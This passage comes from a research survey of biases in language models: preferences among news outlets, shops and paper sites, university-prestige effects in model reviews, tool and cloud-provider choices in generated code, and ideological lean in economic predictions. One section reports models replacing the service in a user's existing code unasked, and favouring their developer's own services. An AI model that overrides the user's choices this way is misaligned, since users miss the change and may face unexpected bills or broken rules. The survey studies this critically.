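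The swaps also do not show that the models were responding to the outlets' politics. Outlets differ in fame and reputation for accuracy, and a preference for famous outlets would look political if most of the famous ones in the sample leaned the same way.

### Searching for products, hotels and papers

In both of these studies, the researchers chose the items that the models compared. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead had 12 models run their own searches for 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. For each request, a model wrote a search query, received up to ten results and picked those worth showing to the user. It saw each result's title, web address and an excerpt, but could not open the page.

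Some websites offer better items than others, so a model might pick a site often because of its items rather than a preference for the source. The researchers therefore divided each request into requirements, such as that a shirt be machine-washable and cost under $50. Another model judged which requirements each result met, without seeing the site's name. The researchers compared two results from different sites only if both met exactly the same requirements. Because models also tend to pick results in certain positions in a list, the researchers repeated each choice until every result had appeared in every position.

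Each comparison had three possible outcomes. The model picked only the first result, picked only the second, or treated them alike by picking both or neither. From these outcomes, the researchers calculated a rating, β, for each site with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors that have not all faced the same opponents. They then converted the rating into a preference score:

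τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν · e^(β/2))

Here ν reflects how often the model treats two results alike, and an average site has a β of 0. For example, if e^β is 4 and ν is 5, the score is 3/15, or 0.20, which means the model would pick that site's results 20 percentage points more often than equivalent results from an average site.

The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 12 models for some of the most frequent sites, in percentage points.

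| Request | Site | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Products | Amazon | −6 | +27 |
| Products | eBay | −18 | +23 |
| Hotels | Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Hotels | Expedia | −21 | −3 |
| Hotels | Facebook | −52 | −19 |
| Papers | arXiv | +16 | +34 |
| Papers | Medium | −26 | −5 |

Every model preferred some sites and avoided others for all three kinds of request, and the models mostly agreed on which. Of the 12 most frequent sites, only Amazon and eBay were clearly preferred by some models and clearly avoided by another. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

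Some of these preferences may be good judgement, because the requirements did not fully cover the kind of page. Among the 20 most frequent sites in the product searches, the ones most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram, none of which is mainly a shop. A product page is more useful to someone who wants to buy a shirt than a video of the same shirt. Similarly, Medium hosts blog posts, and those users had asked for papers. This explanation works less well for Booking.com and Expedia, which offer much the same service.

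### When the worse result wins

Song and colleagues next compared pairs of results that differed by exactly one requirement and counted how often a model picked the worse one. When both results came from sites the model neither clearly preferred nor clearly avoided, it picked the worse one 19% of the time. That rose to 68% when the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, and fell to 2% in the reverse case.

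These figures are medians across the models and the three kinds of request. The values behind the 68% median ranged from 48% to 97%. Avoidance had more effect than attraction. Most models made more of these errors when the better result came from an avoided site than when the worse result came from a preferred site.

The 68% covers only pairs that set a preferred site against an avoided one, and only cases in which the model picked one of the two, so it does not mean that models gave users a worse result two-thirds of the time. Some of the "better" results may have been videos or forum posts, which the user had good reason not to want. The judging model also made mistakes, agreeing with human raters on 85% to 89% of requirements.

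### Hiding and swapping the web address

To isolate the effect of the name, the researchers gave 11 of the models the same search results with the web addresses removed and the sites' names masked in the text. On average, restoring the names raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 percentage points and lowered the scores of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change.

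Much of the preference therefore remained when the names were hidden. Among the most frequent sites, the median score was +15 for preferred ones and −18 for avoided ones. If these scores are typical of the other sites, roughly 60% to 70% of the preference remained.

The remainder could come from real differences between the pages, such as a clearer description or a more suitable type of page. Models may also favour the same kinds of content, as they did when choosing papers with the journals' names hidden. Or they may recognise a site without its name. In one of the team's examples, a masked eBay listing still included an item number and the condition "New with tags", which could identify the site.

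A label swap avoids these problems. The researchers paired results that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. They masked the names in the text and made the model choose one result from each pair, with the original addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders. The table shows how many percentage points more often some of the models chose the same result when it had the preferred site's address.

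| Model | Products | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

For products, Llama 4 Maverick chose an item 82% of the time when it had the preferred address and 18% of the time when it had the avoided one. All 12 models chose items more often with the preferred address in all three kinds of request, although three of the hotel results could be due to chance.

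These effects are much larger than the difference of about six points in the hiding test, probably because the task was different. A model that can pick several results may pick both items in a pair. If it must choose between two equally suitable items, even a slight preference for a name can determine its choice.

### Training on invented shops

Song and colleagues also tested whether training data could create a source preference. They invented six shop names, such as Kelto and Varnis, that no model could have seen before, and grouped them into three pairs. They then trained three small open models on 5,000 pairs of real products. In each product pair, one product met exactly one more requirement than the other, and the training rewarded the model for choosing the product that met more.

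The researchers kept the products and the correct choices the same and changed only how often the better product carried a particular shop's name (50%, 80% or 20% of the time). They then tested the models on new pairs of products that met the same requirements, showing each product under both names and in both positions.

Before training, the models chose each shop about half the time, and they still did so after training with the 50% split. After training with the 80% split, they chose the favoured shop for 70% to 75% of the equal pairs. With the 20% split, they chose it for only 25% to 29%. The shop's name had become a shortcut, because a model could get 80% of the training examples right from the name alone.

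This preference did no harm in the test. If two products look equally good, choosing the shop that has usually had the better one is a reasonable way to break the tie. The researchers did not report whether the trained models would also choose a worse product from the favoured shop, which would be a clearer error.

The same method changed an existing preference for Amazon. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress for 54% to 63% of pairs of equal products. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it for 50% to 52%. When Amazon had the better product only 20% of the time, the models came to favour its competitors.

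The researchers used direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training on paired responses. Their experiment is good evidence that imbalanced post-training data can create a source preference, even if the people rating the responses don't care about the shop. It does not show that the models' existing preferences arose this way, or that they came from the pretraining corpus. Removing the preference for Amazon does not show where it came from either.

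To see whether the models' rankings came from pretraining text, Khan and colleagues counted how often each news outlet appeared together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten open corpora. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had high counts and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. Pretraining text could still be the cause, because the counts did not separate praise from criticism. They also found markedly different preferences in two models built on the same Llama 3.1 base, so post-training probably plays a part.

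### A university's name on a manuscript

A university's name on a manuscript is a less direct sign of quality than the name of a shop or news outlet, which is responsible for what it sells or publishes. Some journals hide the university's name from reviewers. Two teams tested whether the name affects reviews written by models.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o mini act as editor and reviewer for ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal. They gave the papers invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities in the same states, and collected 402,500 responses.

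The less prestigious universities lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. A paper that would otherwise score 80 out of 100 would lose less than a point. The reviewer's rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, but this increase was only just statistically significant. Showing any author and university had a larger effect, lowering the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with anonymous manuscripts.

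Few of the ten papers were close to rejection, because all of them had already passed review at a selective journal. A small penalty could change more decisions among borderline papers.

Howell's team also asked another model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write CVs for the same invented authors. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, much more often to those at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive universities. But a different model had reviewed the papers, and the researchers did not show that such assumptions lowered the scores it gave.

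Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. They attached the names of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities to each paper. For seven of the models, they recorded both the rating the model gave, a whole number from 1 to 10, and a finer score that averages all the possible ratings:

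finer score = Σ r · P(r), summed over r = 1 to 10

P(r) is the probability the model assigned to rating r. Suppose a model gives a paper a 6 with 70% probability, whether the paper carries the name of a famous university or an obscure one. The other 30% falls on 7 under the famous name and on 5 under the obscure one. The paper receives a 6 both times, but the finer scores, which weight each rating by its probability, are 6.3 and 5.7.

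The table shows how often each group of universities received the higher score for the accepted papers. The rest were ties.

| Model | Rating: higher-ranked (%) | Rating: lower-ranked (%) | Finer score: higher-ranked (%) | Finer score: lower-ranked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 68.6 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 1.1 | 56.8 | 27.7 |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 | 5.5 | 65.3 | 29.8 |
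| QwQ-32B | 22.7 | 9.8 | 49.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 6.2 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 | 7.4 | Not measured | Not measured |

Ministral's ratings look almost neutral, but its finer scores usually favoured the higher-ranked university. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that post-training may have masked the preference without removing it. A simpler possibility is that whole-number ratings hide small differences in any model. Even a difference of 0.01 in the finer scores counts as a win, so the 68.6% win rate shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a large one.

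The preference changed the share of papers that crossed the acceptance threshold by about four or five percentage points. QwQ-32B moved 21.4% of the rejected papers above the threshold when they carried a higher-ranked university's name, and 17.5% when they carried a lower-ranked one. It moved 3.2% of the accepted papers below the threshold with a higher-ranked name and 7.9% with a lower-ranked one.

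Some reviews mentioned the university openly. One called it "a good sign" that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon, and another raised a concern that an author at the University of Lagos might lack resources. Models sometimes overcorrected instead, for example by rating a paper from a little-known university slightly more generously on the assumption that it was its author's first. An average can hide such cases, because raised ratings for some authors offset lowered ratings for others.

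### Is a reputable name evidence?

Howell and colleagues call the penalty a bias because the manuscripts were identical, so the university's name carried no information about the work. That was true in the experiment because the researchers assigned the names themselves, but the model had no access to that information. With real submissions, a reviewer who cannot repeat the measurements might reasonably expect fewer mistakes from a well-equipped laboratory with a good record, even if two manuscripts look equally sound.

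A better argument against using the university's name is that peer review is meant to apply the same criteria to every paper. A reviewer has the full manuscript and can look for mistakes in it. Relying on prestige can also strengthen the Matthew effect by making it harder for researchers at little-known universities to build a good record.

Names are more useful when a reader has little other information. Dai and colleagues advise against removing outlets' names from search results, because this would make it harder for a model to tell reputable journalism from unverified claims. In Song's searches, sites whose results met more of the users' requirements also tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.78 among the 20 most frequent sites. A site's name was therefore some guide to quality. But Song's matched comparisons were between results that met the same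 requirements, so the name gave less extra information about quality.

Repetition can also override a model's sensible preference for credible sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on documents that contradicted each other. The models generally preferred information from institutions to claims by individuals or on social media. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference, even though repetition by the same unreliable source should not make a claim more believable.

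### When the price is missing

If a model relies on a name only because other information is missing, supplying that information should remove the preference. Song and colleagues tested this with prices. For example, a user might ask for a shirt under $50 when neither search result gives a price. In one such case, a model chose clothing from Walmart over a similar item on eBay because of "typical Walmart pricing", a reasonable guess that a human shopper might also make.

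The researchers gave five models pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a preferred shop and one from an avoided shop. They then added the same suitable price to both. In a separate test, they left the prices as they were but told the models that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often the models chose the preferred shop's product.

| Model | Original text (%) | Same price added (%) | Told the other shop is cheap (%) |
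|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8 | 64.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 66.2 | 76.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6 | 59.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7 | 88.6 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4 | 93.6 | 73.9 |

If 50% means no preference, adding the price removed about three-quarters of Tulu's preference, half of Llama 3.1's and only 6% of Qwen's. Guesses about price therefore explain much of the preference in some models but little in others.

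The remaining preference is not necessarily prejudice. Shops also differ in delivery, returns and the risk of counterfeits, and the results may have lacked that information too. The products also differed in ways the requirements did not cover, and the researchers did not swap the shops' names in this test. Swapping the names and adding these details one at a time would show how much of the preference remains when the model no longer has to infer them from the shop's name.

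### Reducing the preference

Telling a model to ignore names does not work well. When Song's team told the models that the web address had no relation to the price, their choices hardly changed. Khan's instruction to avoid bias towards any news source also had little effect, and Dai's requests for unbiased citations usually increased the bias.

Telling a model what to look for is more effective than asking it to be neutral. In another of Khan's tests, GPT-4.1 nano chose among Amazon sellers of the same product. It picked the cheapest option 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price.

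Howell and colleagues recommend that journals hide authors' names and universities before giving a manuscript to a model. This may not be enough for papers that have already circulated online. Even without internet access, GPT-4o mini correctly named the authors for six of the ten *PNAS* papers, whose titles and authors had probably entered its training data through earlier versions or press coverage. The researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the papers.

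## Software: familiar languages, libraries and cloud services

Programmers build most software from existing parts. A library is a package of reusable code, and a cloud service is a function, such as speech recognition, that a company runs on its own computers. People who ask a model for a program often let it choose the language, libraries and services. A working product can then reflect the model's preferences without anyone having considered the alternatives.

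### Libraries the task did not need

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested which tools eight models choose when the prompt names none. The models included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 Coder, and the newest came out in November 2024. The researchers first used 525 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with a reference solution for each problem.

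The models most clearly overused NumPy, a library for numerical work. Depending on the model, 35% to 45% of the problems for which it imported NumPy had a reference solution that did not use the library. Those problems did not require NumPy, but using it was not necessarily a mistake, since a problem can have several good solutions.

The prompt also required the models to use at least one external library, one that does not come with Python. One problem was to find the averages of some lists of random numbers, which Python can do without an external library. But when the researchers dropped this requirement for two of the models, use of the popular libraries hardly fell. It fell clearly only when they told the models to keep to Python's standard library unless something else was strictly necessary.

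Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, which was about as much variety as the benchmark allowed, since its reference solutions used only 34. The researchers were surprised that the models used so few, because more than 7,000 Python libraries have over 100,000 downloads.

The researchers also asked the models to write the initial code for five new projects, 100 times each. For a web server, the models used Flask (2010) in 88% of responses and FastAPI (2018) in 9%, although FastAPI had been gaining followers faster on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask.

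### Python for a fast trading platform

Twist and colleagues picked five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, mainly because it runs more slowly than languages such as C++ and Rust. They then tested which languages eight models would use. Python was the language used most often in 23 of the 40 model-project combinations (58%), and no model used Rust for any of the projects. On six sets of ordinary programming problems, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of the problems.

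One of the projects was "a low-latency trading platform", which must react to the market with as little delay as possible. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model to list the best languages for the same project. The table compares the lists with the code.

| Model | First choice in its list | Python's place in its list | Responses using Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | C++ | 5th | 100 |
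| GPT-3.5 | C++ | 3rd | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | C++ | Below 5th or absent | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | C++ | 5th | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rust | 5th | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | C++ | 5th | 100 |
| DeepSeek LLM | C++ | 3rd | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | C++ | 3rd | 53 |

Mistral's other responses contained no code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly avoided Python, but it used Java twice as often as C++, its own first choice.

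A first draft in Python can be sensible, because it is quick to write and a team can rewrite the slow parts later. But the prompt made speed the main requirement, and every model ranked at least two faster languages above Python.

### What a model recommends and what it writes

The language a model recommended most highly was also the one it used most in only seven of the 40 combinations. The researchers also compared the full rankings with a correlation test and found no significant agreement for any language task. That test is a poor measure here, because it also found no significant agreement for the database project, where all eight models recommended the library SQLAlchemy first and used it in at least 99% of their responses. If a model always uses the same tool, all the others tie for last place, which leaves little to compare. The count of seven in 40 is better evidence of the gap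 between what models recommend and what they use.

The models had evidently learned that C++ suits a fast trading platform, but most did not use it when they wrote the code. Similarly, some models followed a rule from medical guidelines only when the prompt named it. One possible but untested explanation for the coding result is that a request to rank languages resembles articles in the training data that compare their speed, while a request for initial code resembles tutorials, many of which use Python.

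The gap is also a reason to distrust a model's account of its own choices. A model that ranks C++ first and then writes Python could probably justify either language, though Twist and colleagues did not ask the models why they had used Python. Such an explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the choice. A user who wants to know which tools a model prefers will learn more by making the same request several times and reading the code than by asking the model.

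### Which companies' services models choose

The choice of a cloud service also determines which company gets paid. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of task, such as sending email or recognising speech. They then identified the provider (the company or project) behind each service in the resulting code.

For prompts that contained no code, they measured how unevenly a model spread its choices with the Gini index, a common measure of inequality:

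GI = Σ (2i − n − 1) · xᵢ / (n · Σ xᵢ), summed over i = 1 to n

Here n is the number of providers and xᵢ is the number of times the model used provider i, with providers ordered from least to most used. The index is 0 if the model uses every provider equally often. If it uses one of five providers 96 times and the other four once each, the index is 0.76.

The median across models and tasks was 0.80. Each model used Google more than any other provider in 8 to 13 of the 30 kinds of task. For speech recognition, more than 78% of all the programs used Google's service, as did 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered services for 15 of the tasks. Most models favoured Amazon for these, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 favoured Google, and hardly any model favoured Microsoft.

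As with citations, favouring a few services is not necessarily an error. Some may be much better than others, and real markets are concentrated too.

### Services replaced in the user's own code

The study began when one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program with missing variables. The program used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, which the researchers describe as a paid service. Given the same request, GPT-3.5 fixed the error and kept Dragonfly.

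Zhang and colleagues gave the models programs that already used a particular service and asked for help with them. The models switched to another provider in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often (3.9%), and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 least often (1.4%). The models switched most often when fixing errors or translating a program from Python into Java, and in only 0.3% of responses when adding tests or new functions.

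Some of the replacements in translated programs may have been necessary, because not every Python library has a Java version. Google was the most common replacement, but it accounted for only 14.9% of the total. The replacements also followed a different pattern from the models' choices in new programs. Many of them may therefore have come from a general tendency to rewrite code rather than a preference for a particular company.

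Even if a model replaces a service in only 2% of cases, this matters to someone who uses it every day, because the change is easy to miss. In a small study, 87% of participants did not directly notice the replacement and accepted the code. They could face unexpected bills or break an employer's rule against using a competitor's service.

### Training data or company interest?

Zhang and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data, so they compared how often the models used each provider's services with that provider's market share. They expected a provider with more customers to appear in more of the code that models learn from. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In the models' programs for cloud hosting, Amazon's services appeared more than 30% of the time and Microsoft's 2%.

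The researchers conclude that other factors must also matter, such as how developers collect and process the data. But the result does not rule out training data as the cause, because market share is a poor measure of how often a provider appears in text. Market share measures sales, including sales to companies that keep their code private, and public tutorials may favour Amazon much more than the market does. The researchers also asked for "open-source services" in their prompts, which makes the comparison with a market for paid ones less meaningful.

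Company interest cannot explain the whole pattern either. It might explain why Gemini favours Google, but not why DeepSeek uses Google's speech service or why Llama favours Google over Amazon.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. On 20 programming tasks, it compares ten leading models whose developers have services to sell with three control models whose developers do not. If a model favoured Google's services only because those services are common in public code, the controls should favour them too. Six of the ten models significantly favoured their own company's services, by up to 18.8 percentage points.

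The effect reached 39.2 points when the models worked as agents, building a project over many steps. Agents also tended to keep using the company's services, in up to 90.3% of cases, in later files that did not depend on the earlier choice. A small preference at the start can therefore commit much of a project to one company.

This is good evidence that some models favour their own companies, but it does not show that the companies intended it. A company could reward its model for choosing its services. It could also create the same preference accidentally by training the model on its own manuals and internal code, or on examples written by employees who know its products best. In the experiment with invented shops, unequal post-training examples were enough to create a preference for a name. Finding out whether a company intended the preference would require its training records. An experiment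 could at least test whether the company's own material contributes to the preference, by training one copy of a model with that material and one without.

### Outdated functions

Software also changes after a model has learned it. When maintainers replace a library function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, a warning to stop using it because a later version may remove it. But old code stays online. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites research in which programmers eventually replaced only 22% of deprecated uses. A training corpus can therefore contain many more examples of the old function than of the new one.

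In a 2024 study of eight Python libraries, Wang and colleagues found that models used deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time, according to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026). *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that the main factor in that study was how recent the training data were.

Later models still had trouble writing code for particular versions of a library. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests this ability, and *When LLMs Lag Behind* puts the success rate of leading models at 48% to 51%. In one example, a coding assistant failed to write a working call to a mathematical function even though it could look the function up on the web. The benchmark scores predate the current models, but training on newer text cannot fully solve the problem because libraries keep changing. In September 2026, *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* still described outdated suggestions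 as a challenge for code completion.

### The case for popular tools

Popularity is often a good sign in software, because many people run a popular library every day and report the faults they find. A programmer with a problem can also usually find an answer online. Twist and colleagues add that well-known tools make code easier to read, share and reproduce, and that Python suits beginners. It is also easier to hire someone to maintain a program written in Python than one written in an obscure language. Twist and colleagues measure newer alternatives by their growth in GitHub stars, which reflects attention rather than quality, and an older library may gain stars slowly because most of its potential users already have it.

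A model may also write code more reliably when it uses popular tools. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu et al., 2026) tested models on thousands of programming problems and found significantly higher success rates for mainstream languages and frameworks than for niche ones. *Multi-LCB*, which translates Python problems into other languages, tested 20 models and found large differences in performance between languages, as well as signs of overfitting to Python.

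This weakness also affects newer models. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* tested five recent models as coding agents in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. In unfamiliar languages, the agents repeatedly wrote programs that would not compile, and they sometimes wrote a first version in Python instead. If an agent can't write working Rust, a user who needs the program today may be better off with Python, even though it runs more slowly.

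This defence holds for much of the evidence on libraries. Choosing Flask over FastAPI is an error only if the project needs something Flask lacks. An unnecessary NumPy dependency adds a package to install and update, but usually does little harm.

The defence is weaker for the trading platform, because Python's popularity does not make it faster. The study recorded only which languages the models used and did not test the programs, so it cannot show whether the same models would have written working C++. *Programming Language Confusion* (2025) found that ten popular models sometimes wrote in a different language from the one requested, most notably Python. The code was usually valid in that language, but a company whose other software is in C# may have no use for it.

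A tool's popularity does not justify replacing a service that the user has already chosen, unless that service cannot do the job. Nor does it justify using deprecated functions, which maintainers want people to abandon even when they are still the popular choice. Popularity also does not explain why a model favours its own developer's services more than the control models do.

The popular choice may have drawbacks for everyone else even when it is best for the user. If models write popular languages better, more people will use those languages and produce more code for later models to learn from. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* warns that this cycle could reduce the variety of programming languages. Its experiments measured how model performance differs between languages, but didn't test whether this affects which ones programmers adopt. The cycle may be weaker in existing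 projects, since Twist and colleagues cite early evidence that coding agents use a wider range of libraries there.

### Prompts and other remedies

The gap between the languages models recommend and the ones they use is easy to narrow. Twist and colleagues repeated the five projects on language choice with GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Coder, using three prompts that made the models consider the language before writing code. Originally, the language a model ranked first was the one it used most in three of the ten combinations of model and project. With the new prompts, the two matched in 23 of 30 combinations of model, project and prompt. GPT-4o mini had always written the trading platform in Python, but when it had to list the best languages first, it used C++ every time. Changing the temperature had little effect.

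Zhang and colleagues tested prompts meant to stop models from replacing the user's service. They tried to include equal numbers of programs that had and had not previously led to a replacement, so the replacement rates in the table are much higher than the usual 2%. Each rate is an average across the seven models.

| Added instruction | Responses that replaced the service (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9 |
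| Think step by step | 26.8 |
| Be fair and objective | 43.6 |
| Do not change the service | 19.9 |
| Use the original service, by name | 10.0 |

Asking for fairness made the problem worse, perhaps because it gave the models a reason to reconsider the user's choice. Naming the service worked best, but the user has to expect the problem. For new programs, most prompts did not spread the choice of providers more evenly. Asking for five versions with different services lowered the Gini index by 0.10 on average, but the user then had to compare five programs.

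Deprecated functions are easier to correct automatically because maintainers have usually published the replacement. A program can detect the old function in a model's code, insert the new one and let the model continue, but this makes code completion slower and uses more computation. To avoid the delay, researchers have also tried changing the model itself. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* edits the model's weights to correct outdated recommendations, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* trains the model to forget the old functions. Developers would have to repeat either process as libraries change.

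## Economics: when one kind of finding is easier for a model to accept

Economists often disagree about what a policy will do. Those who favour markets tend to expect a higher minimum wage to cost jobs, while those who favour government intervention tend to expect employment to hold up. A model that has absorbed one of these expectations may apply it everywhere, including in places where researchers measured the opposite. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested 20 models for this by asking them to predict the results of published studies. (A different Lee led the finance study with balanced arguments for buying and selling.)

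### Where the claims and the right answers come from

The claims come from an earlier benchmark, *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to extract 10,490 statements of cause and effect from 2,595 papers. Each paper first circulated through the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, and later appeared in one of eight leading economics and finance journals.

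Each claim has a cause, an outcome and a short description of the place, period and policy. The right answer is the result of the analysis that the paper's authors preferred: a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect or a mixed effect. Three economics professors checked 206 claims and found the recorded direction at least mostly correct in 97.6% of them.

For the new study, researchers asked four language models which result a supporter of intervention and a supporter of markets would expect for each claim. They called a claim contested when the models' majority answers for the two sides differed, which happened for 1,056 claims, about one in ten. The published result matched the pro-intervention expectation in 507 of them and the pro-market expectation in 371. It matched neither in the other 178, which the researchers left out of the comparison.

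For studies of the minimum wage, for example, the labelling models might decide that a supporter of markets would expect employment to fall and a supporter of intervention would expect no significant change. If a study of one region found that employment fell, that claim goes in the pro-market group. A tested model then reads about the region and the policy, but not the result, and chooses one of the four answers. "No significant effect" would be an error in the pro-intervention direction. If a study of another region found no significant effect, that claim goes in the pro-intervention group and the same answer is correct.

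### Unequal error as a measure of lean

A model that always gave the pro-intervention answer would get every claim in one group right and every claim in the other wrong. A weaker preference for that answer should produce a smaller gap in accuracy between the groups. The table shows results for some of the models, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Model | Accuracy on pro-intervention results (%) | Accuracy on pro-market results (%) | Gap (points) |
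|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5 | 55.3 | +20.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5 | 58.2 | +17.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5 | 48.2 | +17.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 | +10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 |
| Average of all 20 | 70.3 | 59.8 | +10.5 |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on pro-intervention results. The average gap was largest in healthcare (20.2 points) and in welfare and redistribution (14.7), and smallest in trade (1.0). The gaps for individual areas are less certain than the overall gap, because healthcare has about 100 claims and trade only 38. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference.

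This method avoids a problem with questionnaires, which reveal preferences rather than errors. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) put the same political questions to ChatGPT 100 times and found that its answers favoured the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, asked models to score economic policies from 0 to 100 based on their forecast effects. High unemployment lowered GPT-4o mini's score by about 16 points, while high growth raised it by only three. Someone who cares more about jobs than growth has no reason to call that difference an error.

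When researchers score predictions against published results, nobody has to decide which ideology is right. The studies of state-scripted news had no such standard.

### Are pro-market results harder to predict?

The gap could also arise because the pro-market claims are harder. To check, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each claim from 1 to 5, then compared 352 claims from each group with the same mix of fields and difficulty. The gap fell only slightly, to 9.5 points.

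This check is limited because GPT-5 mini, which rated the claims' difficulty, was also one of the tested models and saw the correct answers when rating. If it expected pro-market results less often, it may have rated those claims as harder, and matching claims by difficulty would then hide part of the lean. It could also have rated some hard claims as too easy. A better check would test whether economists with varied views also make more errors on the same group of contested claims.

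Another possible cause is the direction of the result. In the original benchmark, 19 models correctly predicted 80% of the increases in economics, 66% of the decreases and 18% of the findings of no effect. That difference is much larger than the ideological one. If pro-intervention results were more often increases, a general tendency to predict increases would look like a political lean. Adjusting for direction reduced the estimated advantage of pro-intervention claims by about a tenth, but the odds of a correct answer were still about 50% higher for them.

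The sorting also relied on language models. Two economists reviewed 126 classifications, and one accepted 94% of them while the other accepted 98%. But the labelling models were given each paper's title, which can hint at its result, and they came from some of the same families as the tested models. If a labelling model's prediction influenced what it listed as the pro-intervention view, the tested models' answers would tend to match that view for reasons unrelated to ideology.

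### A sound prior can produce unequal error

A model can make unequal errors even if its expectations match the published evidence. Of the 878 results in the comparison, 57.7% were pro-intervention. When the models gave one of the two contested answers, they gave the pro-intervention one at almost the same rate, 59.5%.

Suppose a model knows half the answers and guesses the rest in the same proportions as the published results. Its accuracy would be:

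- on pro-intervention results, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.577, or 78.9%;
- on pro-market results, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.423, or 71.2%.

The gap is 7.7 points, even though the model's prior matches the base rate exactly. Comparing equal numbers of claims from each group does not remove the gap, because the model answers each claim separately and would guess the same way. The study is therefore good evidence that most of the models were less reliable when the result was pro-market, but much weaker evidence that they expected too many pro-intervention results.

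The published results may themselves be skewed. Lee and colleagues note that economists choose which questions to study and that some results are easier to publish than others. If journals preferred studies in which a policy worked, a model trained on those journals would have the same bias and still score well on the benchmark, which can detect bias only relative to the published literature.

### Training data as a suspected cause

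The best evidence on the cause comes from two Qwen models that the researchers tested before and after post-training. The gap grew from 11.5 to 16.4 points in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 9.9 to 20.3 points in the 8-billion-parameter one. Pretraining therefore seems to have produced part of the gap in these models, and post-training increased it.

This does not show what in the pretraining text was responsible. The researchers did not count pro-intervention and pro-market arguments in a corpus or train a model on a different mix. The earlier benchmark study found no significant link between how often a paper was cited and how accurate models were on its claims, so the fame of individual papers is an unlikely explanation. The models could still have learned a general expectation from thousands of articles, news reports and discussions.

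Post-training could produce the same pattern without any imbalance in the corpus. If raters slightly prefer answers in which a health programme helps patients, a model rewarded for such answers may also become more likely to predict that result from studies. The researchers also cite work in which training models to be truthful strengthened a left-leaning tendency in larger models.

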